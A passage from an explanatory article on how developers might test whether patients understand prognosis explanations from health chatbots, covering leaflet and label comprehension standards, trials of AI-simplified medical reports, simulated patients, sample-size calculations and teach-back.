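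The difference makes sense because an oncologist can spot a wrong stage or an outdated reference class and a patient often can't. But whether a product is a medical device also depends on what its maker intends it for. A company that builds a careful prognosis tool for patients faces regulation, while a general chatbot sold for no medical purpose may answer the same question without being regulated. That gives developers an incentive to be vague about their medical ambitions.

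State laws have focused on disclosure. Under California's AB 3030, which took effect in January 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must say so and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. California's AB 489, in effect since January 2026, forbids AI products to imply that a licensed professional is giving the advice. A Texas law that took effect the same month requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care. AB 3030 and the Texas law don't cover someone who asks a general chatbot a question at home, because no provider is involved.

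## Testing patient comprehension before release

Before a company can sell a new medicine in the European Union, it has to consult patients to make sure the leaflet is clear and easy to use. A general chatbot can explain the same medicine to millions of people without any such test. A developer who wants to test a chatbot this way has to decide what counts as understanding, because a patient can understand part of a forecast but misunderstand the rest.

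### What a patient should be able to do

Ancker and colleagues separate several abilities that people often lump together as comprehension. They include identifying a number in a text, recalling it after the text has gone, picking the largest or smallest of several chances, and calculating something from a chance. The invented patient also has to work out what the figures mean for her choice and then act on them. A developer could test her with questions like these:

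| What she has to do | Question | Good answer | Sign of a misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the number | "Of 100 women who take the drug, how many are alive after ten years?" | 84 | 97 |
| Recall it | The same question two weeks later, without the text | 84, or close to it | 4 |
| Compare the options | "How many more women are alive with the drug than without it?" | 4 | 84 |
| Say what it means | "How would you explain this drug to your sister?" | Most women live either way, a few more live with the drug, and a few have a serious complication | "It means I'll survive" |
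| Act on it | "Anna would accept almost any side effect for a slightly better chance of living. Beth thinks months of treatment are too high a price for a small gain. What might each decide?" | Anna takes the drug and Beth declines | Both should take it |

Researchers often don't distinguish between finding information in a text and recalling it from memory. Ancker and colleagues had to combine the two because many papers didn't make clear whether participants could still see the text when they answered. Developers should test both, since a patient can scroll back through the chat at home but may have to rely on memory at the clinic.

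The question about Anna and Beth tests whether the patient can connect the figures to a person's values. It doesn't cover the patient's own choice, because either choice could be right for her. A test that counted "I would take the drug" as a correct answer would reward the assistant for persuading people.

### Exact numbers and gist

According to fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of how people remember and use information, people store a message in several forms at once, including its exact wording or numbers (the verbatim form) and its basic meaning (the gist). The theory predicts that people decide using the simplest gist that distinguishes their options.

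A recall test can pass a patient who misunderstands a drug's benefit and fail one who is better prepared to decide. The first patient might remember "84" a month later but believe that the drug saves 84 women in 100. The second might forget every figure but remember that most women live either way and that the drug helps a few and seriously harms a few.

Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024), in *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, tested the theory on 205 online workers. The workers used a tool that reports statistics about how a web link spreads, such as that the most active 10% of accounts posted 52.37% of the shares. The researchers also told some workers what the figures meant, for example that this percentage is suspiciously high. Those workers were better at spotting links that might belong to a coordinated misinformation campaign than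 workers who had only the statistics. The study was not about health, but a patient who reads "3 in 100" without knowing whether that is a lot has a similar problem.

Gist is harder to score than recall because it includes a judgement. "The drug helps a little" and "the drug makes almost no difference" are both fair summaries of 4 extra survivors in 100, but "the drug harms far more women than it helps" is not. Developers should agree with patients and clinicians on which summaries are acceptable before the test, or the scorers may accept only those that favour treatment. Explaining the gist can also persuade patients. Gleaves and Broniatowski cite a study in which icon arrays that explained the gist of a medicine's risks and benefits increased patients' willingness to take it the most, especially among people with low numeracy. Greater willingness doesn't show that those patients understood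 the medicine better.

### Why "I understood" is a poor measure

Many researchers measure comprehension the easiest way, by asking patients whether they understood. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a systematic review, found 38 studies in which people assessed reports simplified by a language model. Its main outcomes were ratings and readability formulas, and only 387 of the evaluators were lay people.

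People can't report a misunderstanding they are unaware of. Someone who mistakenly thinks that the drug saves 84 women will say that the explanation was clear. Self-ratings of understanding tended to be too high in the small IVF survey and too low in the diabetes study, so a developer can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount.

In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 576 people at a German hospital either an original medical document, such as a scan report, or a version that ChatGPT had simplified. Participants rated the text and then answered five multiple-choice questions about it. The simplified texts got better ratings and led to more correct answers. For the MRI report, participants answered 80.3% of questions correctly with the simplified version and 53.7% with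 the original.

Here the ratings and the scores agreed, but one in five answers about the simplified MRI report was still wrong. The researchers also received 439 comprehension responses and 473 ratings, both well short of 576. If the people who found the text hardest skipped the questions, the scores are too high.

Open questions are a more demanding test of comprehension. In *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) studied hospital discharge letters rewritten by GPT-4 and asked 48 people to explain the letters in their own words. Doctors had listed 24 points that a patient should take from each letter, half of them facts to remember and half ideas to understand. Two clinicians scored the answers without knowing which version each person had read.

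Readers fully stated 45.7% of the points after reading GPT-4's version and 38.5% after reading the original. They missed 24.3% of the points entirely with GPT-4's version, even though they could look back at the text. They did worse on ideas than on facts with both versions. The readers were trained patient actors, most with university degrees, so real patients might well miss more.

When GPT-4 rewrote the letters, it dropped 5 of the 72 points, and the researchers left these out of the analysis for both versions. This makes sense for comparing two writing styles, but a release test should include them. If an assistant never mentions the 3 serious complications, the patient doesn't know about them, and her answer about them should count as wrong.

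### Pass marks for leaflets and labels

The European Commission's guideline for testing medicine leaflets, available on the website of Kosovo's medicines agency (AKPPM, 2025), describes interviews with at least 20 people like those who will use the medicine. After a pilot with three to six people, an interviewer asks each participant 12 to 15 questions in no more than 45 minutes. The questions use different words from the leaflet so that participants can't answer by matching phrases, and participants answer in their own words.

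For a medicine leaflet to pass a user test, 90% of participants must find the information, and 90% of those must show that they understand it. Sherwood, an assessor at Sweden's medicines agency, multiplies the two in the presentation *User test* to get 81%. In practice, the guideline requires 16 of 20 people to find the answer, understand it and know what to do. The leaflet must reach this mark on every question, so a good score on how to store the tablets can't make up for a bad one on side effects.

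Twenty people are enough to find bad sentences but too few to measure comprehension precisely. If only 70% of all patients would answer a question correctly, at least 16 of 20 participants will still do so in about one test in four. The test mainly helps writers improve the leaflet, which they revise after each round of interviews. *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (2013) describes testing a summary of a medicine's approval in four rounds of ten people.

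Passing a comprehension test doesn't guarantee that patients will understand the leaflet at home. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports that the Commission later found the language of leaflets often too complex, especially for older people and those with low literacy.

American regulators use a larger, more statistical test for medicines that people buy without a prescription. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) asks the company to choose the label's most important messages in advance and set a target for each, based on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. The company meets a target only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct answers is above it. Quirk's, a trade magazine for market researchers, gives the example of an 85% target that may take 90% correct answers to meet. With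 200 participants, that is about 180 people.

The FDA's advice on comprehension questions works well for prognosis. After a closed question, the interviewer should ask "Why did you say that?", since someone guessing between two options is right half the time. Multiple-choice questions should include "I don't know". They shouldn't offer "talk to a doctor" where that is the correct answer, because people who don't know choose it for sounding respectable. The FDA also wants tests to include enough people with low literacy for their results to be analysed separately, and advises companies to measure literacy with a validated test because years of schooling are a poor guide.

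The FDA warns that label comprehension studies don't predict behaviour, which needs a separate study of people using the product. Its label studies also have no comparison group, so they can show that 88% of people understood a label but not that fewer would have understood a different one.

### Why a chatbot is harder to test

In a leaflet test, all 20 participants read the same text. When 20 participants ask an assistant about an invented patient's drug, each may read a different answer, because the wording changes with the question and can vary even when the question is the same. A participant may then get a comprehension question wrong because she misread the explanation or because the explanation itself was bad. The developer has to keep every conversation to find out which happened.

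A patient can be left with the wrong idea because the assistant misstates the benefit or because the patient misunderstands a correct statement. If the assistant states the benefit correctly in 95% of conversations and 85% of patients who read a correct statement understand it, about 81% of patients will understand the benefit correctly. Sherwood uses the same multiplication for leaflets, but the assistant has to state the benefit correctly again for each patient.

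Testing takes more work when a chatbot answers in several languages. European rules usually require a leaflet to be tested in only one language and then carefully translated. A chatbot instead writes a new answer in each language, and *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that answers in other languages are substantially less accurate and less consistent than those in English. A good test score in English is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot will do well in Turkish.

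DeVerna and colleagues also point out that only the company can see what a chatbot told a patient. They describe a man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and was hospitalized with bromide poisoning. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they never knew exactly what he had read.

### What happened when real people used chatbots

The best evidence for testing with people comes from an Oxford-led experiment, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what care they needed and which conditions might explain the symptoms. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

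When given the full descriptions directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the comparison group at choosing care, and the comparison group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

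In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out details that the chatbot needed. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but roughly half of these suggestions never reached the person's final answer. The chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct, and people weren't very good at choosing among them. Two people who described very similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage got opposite advice, one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

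Bean and colleagues collected these data in 2024, and today's models are much stronger and may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining an illness, and none of the tasks involved survival. But a better model doesn't automatically ensure that patients understand what they read. Even if an assistant always displays "84 in 100", many women could still be unable to say what it means.

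A trial with cancer patients shows a different risk, that people may understand a text well even when it is wrong. *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025) reports on 200 people who had routine CT scans to check on their cancer. Half received the ordinary report, and half received a version that Llama 3.3 had simplified and a radiologist had to review. The researchers assigned patients alternately, not at random.

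Simplified reports cut typical reading time from 7 minutes to 2. Patients who received them had about 13 times the odds of rating their comprehension higher. These were the patients' own ratings, so the trial doesn't show how many could have explained their results correctly. The radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%. Severe factual errors occurred in 4% of reports, and severe omissions also occurred in 4%.

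A patient at home has no radiologist to catch such errors, and a clear, fluent report gives her less reason to suspect them. According to The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (2025), the researchers advised patients not to simplify their reports with a chatbot unless a doctor helps or checks the result. Developers therefore need separate tests for whether the assistant's answers match their source and whether patients understand them.

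### Simulated patients

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so many developers have a language model play the patient. *DischargeSim* (2025) describes a simulated patient that discusses a hospital discharge with a chatbot, then takes an exam using only that conversation. It answered 85% of the questions correctly after talking to GPT-5-mini and 53% after talking to the weakest model. This method quickly shows which chatbots leave things out. But the score depends on how well a language model reads, and real patients may be afraid of dying or have trouble subtracting 80 from 84, so it may overstate how much they would understand.

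Bean and colleagues tested how well simulation predicts what people do by replacing their participants with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people. For 26 of the 30 pairings of chatbot and medical problem, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never, while real people varied. The simulated patients' success at naming conditions was unrelated to which problems real people found hard.

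*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong, and many rated the results more generously. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) found that simulated patients got the clinical content largely right but hesitated less and sounded more negative than human patient actors. These differences matter in conversations about prognosis, where a pause or a vague first question may be the only sign that a patient is frightened.

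Developers can make simulated patients vaguer and more forgetful. In *VeriSim* (2026), human evaluators rated the realism of one such system at 4.05 out of 5. Yet *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) cautions that judging conversations one at a time can miss patterns that separate simulated users from real ones. For example, a hundred conversations could each look plausible even though no patient ever changes the subject. According to *EmoPatient* (2026), most simulators also treat emotion as a side issue.

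Simulation is still useful for finding weak points before recruiting anyone. Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, ran 500 simulated conversations with an AI decision aid for choosing an antidepressant. They varied how the patients spoke. One might say "my morning pill for my nerves", while another might name the drug and dose. The aid's first guess at what a patient meant was right 81.9% of the time for patients with proficient health literacy and 47.6% for those with limited health literacy, for whom its recommendations were also less accurate.

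Language models simulated the patients with limited literacy, so the size of the gap among real patients is unknown. But the result would still tell a developer to recruit people with limited literacy first. Developers have good reason to fix an assistant that does badly with simulated patients, but if it does well, they have reason only to start testing it with people.

### A protocol for a release test

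The developer should first list what patients must understand. For the invented patient, the list would include the 80 and 84 survivors, the difference of 4, the 3 serious complications, the ten-year period, and that nobody can say which group she will be in. Each item needs a question, a set of acceptable answers and a pass mark before anyone sees a result, so that nobody is tempted to drop the questions patients answered poorly.

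The next step is to collect real questions, with users' permission, and run them through the assistant. Some should be short, misspelled or incomplete, and others anxious, because anxious wording made earlier chatbots leave out numbers. A reviewer then checks every figure in the answers, along with its outcome, time horizon and reference class, against the source.

Suppose the checker finds no wrong number in 300 answers. If the true error rate were p, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be (1 − p)^300. Setting this chance to 5% gives

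(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a sample of 300 answers contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives roughly this upper limit. In Stephan and colleagues' study, the ten clean simplifications of each document rule out only error rates above about 26% for that document.

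The 1% limit applies only to questions like those in the sample. If 60 of the 300 questions came from anxious patients, 60 answers without an error rule out only error rates above about 5% for that group, so the developer should sample 300 questions from anxious patients too. Asking one question 300 times shows only that the assistant answers that question reliably. One wrong figure in 300 answers would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. Even 1% may be too high, as it would mean 1,000 wrong forecasts among 100,000 patients. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without an error.

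The developer can then recruit patients, first people who imagine being the invented patient and later people who face such a decision. Bean and colleagues also recommend starting with imaginary cases, which limit the risk to participants, and gradually making the tests more realistic. The sample needs quotas for people with low numeracy and for speakers of each language the assistant supports. Staff should measure numeracy directly, and they should exclude health professionals, as the leaflet test does.

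Participants should ask the assistant questions in their own words. If the developer gives them a perfect prompt or a saved answer, the test skips the step where many of the Oxford conversations went wrong.

A comparison group shows whether the assistant is good enough to replace or supplement what patients have now. This group could get the same figures from a clinician or a decision aid. *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025) describes a design in which an expert, a non-expert or a chatbot explained a discharge note to people playing patients, who couldn't see the note. Each of these participants took a health literacy test first. They came from a university, so the group probably included few people who struggle to read.

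The number of participants depends on how much worse than the comparison an acceptable assistant may be. Suppose 80% of patients understand the key claims with a decision aid, and the developer wants to show that the assistant is no more than 10 percentage points worse. The developer wants at most a 2.5% chance of passing an assistant that really is 10 points worse, and a 90% chance of passing one that is equally good. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 1.28 in the standard formula:

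n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 337 patients in each group

The 0.8 × 0.2 appears once for each group and measures how much the results vary by chance. With 337 patients per group, the assistant could score up to about 4 points below the decision aid and still pass, because the confidence interval extends about 6 points below the observed difference. If a quarter of participants skipped the comprehension questions, as in Stephan and colleagues' study, the developer would need to recruit about 450 people per group. The developer would also be wise to repeat the analysis with the missing answers counted as wrong.

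Choosing a 10-point margin is a value judgement, since it means accepting that up to 10 more patients in 100 may misunderstand their chances. A 5-point margin would require four times as many people, or about 1,345 per group. A wider margin is easier to defend if patients would otherwise get no explanation than if the assistant replaces a nurse who explains the figures well.

The pass mark should apply to the lowest-scoring group. Suppose 300 participants with high numeracy score 90% and 100 with low numeracy score 55%. The average is 81%, even though nearly half of the people who most need a clear explanation have misunderstood. Results from small groups are also imprecise. If 48 of 60 people with low numeracy answer correctly, they score 80%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 68% to 88%.

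Repeating the full comparison for every group would be very expensive. An alternative is to require the lower end of each group's confidence interval to be above a fixed mark, as the FDA does with labels. If 80% of people with low numeracy really understand, testing about 200 of them would give the developer a 90% chance of showing that the figure is above 70%. If the assistant fails in Turkish, the developer can still release it in the languages where it passed.

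The developer has to test again when the assistant changes. The FDA may ask for a new study when a company makes a substantive change to a label, and a new language model can change every sentence an assistant writes. The developer should keep using one version of the model until the next one passes testing. For each update, the developer should rerun the automatic checks on the 300 questions, and run a smaller test with patients if the explanations look different.

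European regulators allow a company to rely on an earlier test of a similar leaflet, which they call bridging, though Sherwood is doubtful about combining three or more earlier tests. Repeated updates to an assistant create a similar problem. If each of four updates lowers comprehension by 3 points, every version will look acceptable compared with the one before, but the last will be 12 points worse than the first. The developer should therefore compare each new version's result with the original result.

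### Teach-back during the conversation

A release test measures comprehension across groups of patients, but an assistant can also use teach-back to check each patient's understanding. It could write, "I'd like to check that I explained this clearly. How would you describe what the drug does?" This wording makes clear that the assistant is checking its explanation, not the patient. Interviewers make the same distinction in leaflet tests.

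The evidence for teach-back comes from studies of human staff and is mixed. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease*, a review of how nurses and others have used the method, lists knowledge and self-care among the most consistent improvements. But *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* cites a recent meta-analysis of adults that found no consistent effect on knowledge, based on evidence of low or very low certainty. Part of the trouble is that researchers use the term for anything from one question at the end of a visit to whole programmes with pictures and follow-up calls.

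Even in a study where teach-back did better than routine care, many patients did not fully understand what they were taught. Among patients who had surgery for a tear in the aorta, 55% of those whose nurses used teach-back fully mastered the material, compared with 40% of those under routine care, according to *The impact of nursing intervention based on teach-back method on self-management behavior*. Each group had 105 patients.

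It is not clear that an assistant can judge a patient's explanation as well as a nurse can. It has to recognise a correct explanation in unfamiliar words and find the mistake in a wrong one. If the patient writes, "So it saves 84 of us," the assistant should reply that 84 is the total number alive, and that 80 of them would be alive without the drug, so it saves about 4. Developers can test this by having people write a few hundred right and wrong explanations and checking whether the assistant sorts them correctly. The assistant should compare each explanation with the fixed list of claims, because a general impression that the patient "seems to understand" could be as generous as the simulated users' ratings.

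Speech makes comprehension harder to test. *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry*, a review that proposes AI-run teach-back, cites word error rates of 10% to 15% when software transcribes organised clinical conversations. The review argues that small errors seldom change the meaning, which is fair for most sentences, but one misheard word can matter a great deal when a patient is stating a risk. If the software hears "forty more women" when the patient said "four more women", the assistant will correct someone who was right. A voice assistant should repeat the number it heard and ask the patient to confirm it.

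Teach-back can't replace the release test, because the same assistant would explain the figures and mark the answers. Someone else should ask the test questions, after the conversation and again some weeks later. Once the assistant is in use, patients' teach-back answers can give early warning of a problem, if patients agree to share them. If the share who describe the benefit correctly at the first attempt drops from 80% to 70% after an update, the developer should restore the earlier version and find out why. That figure leaves out patients who close the chat without answering, so the developer should count them separately.
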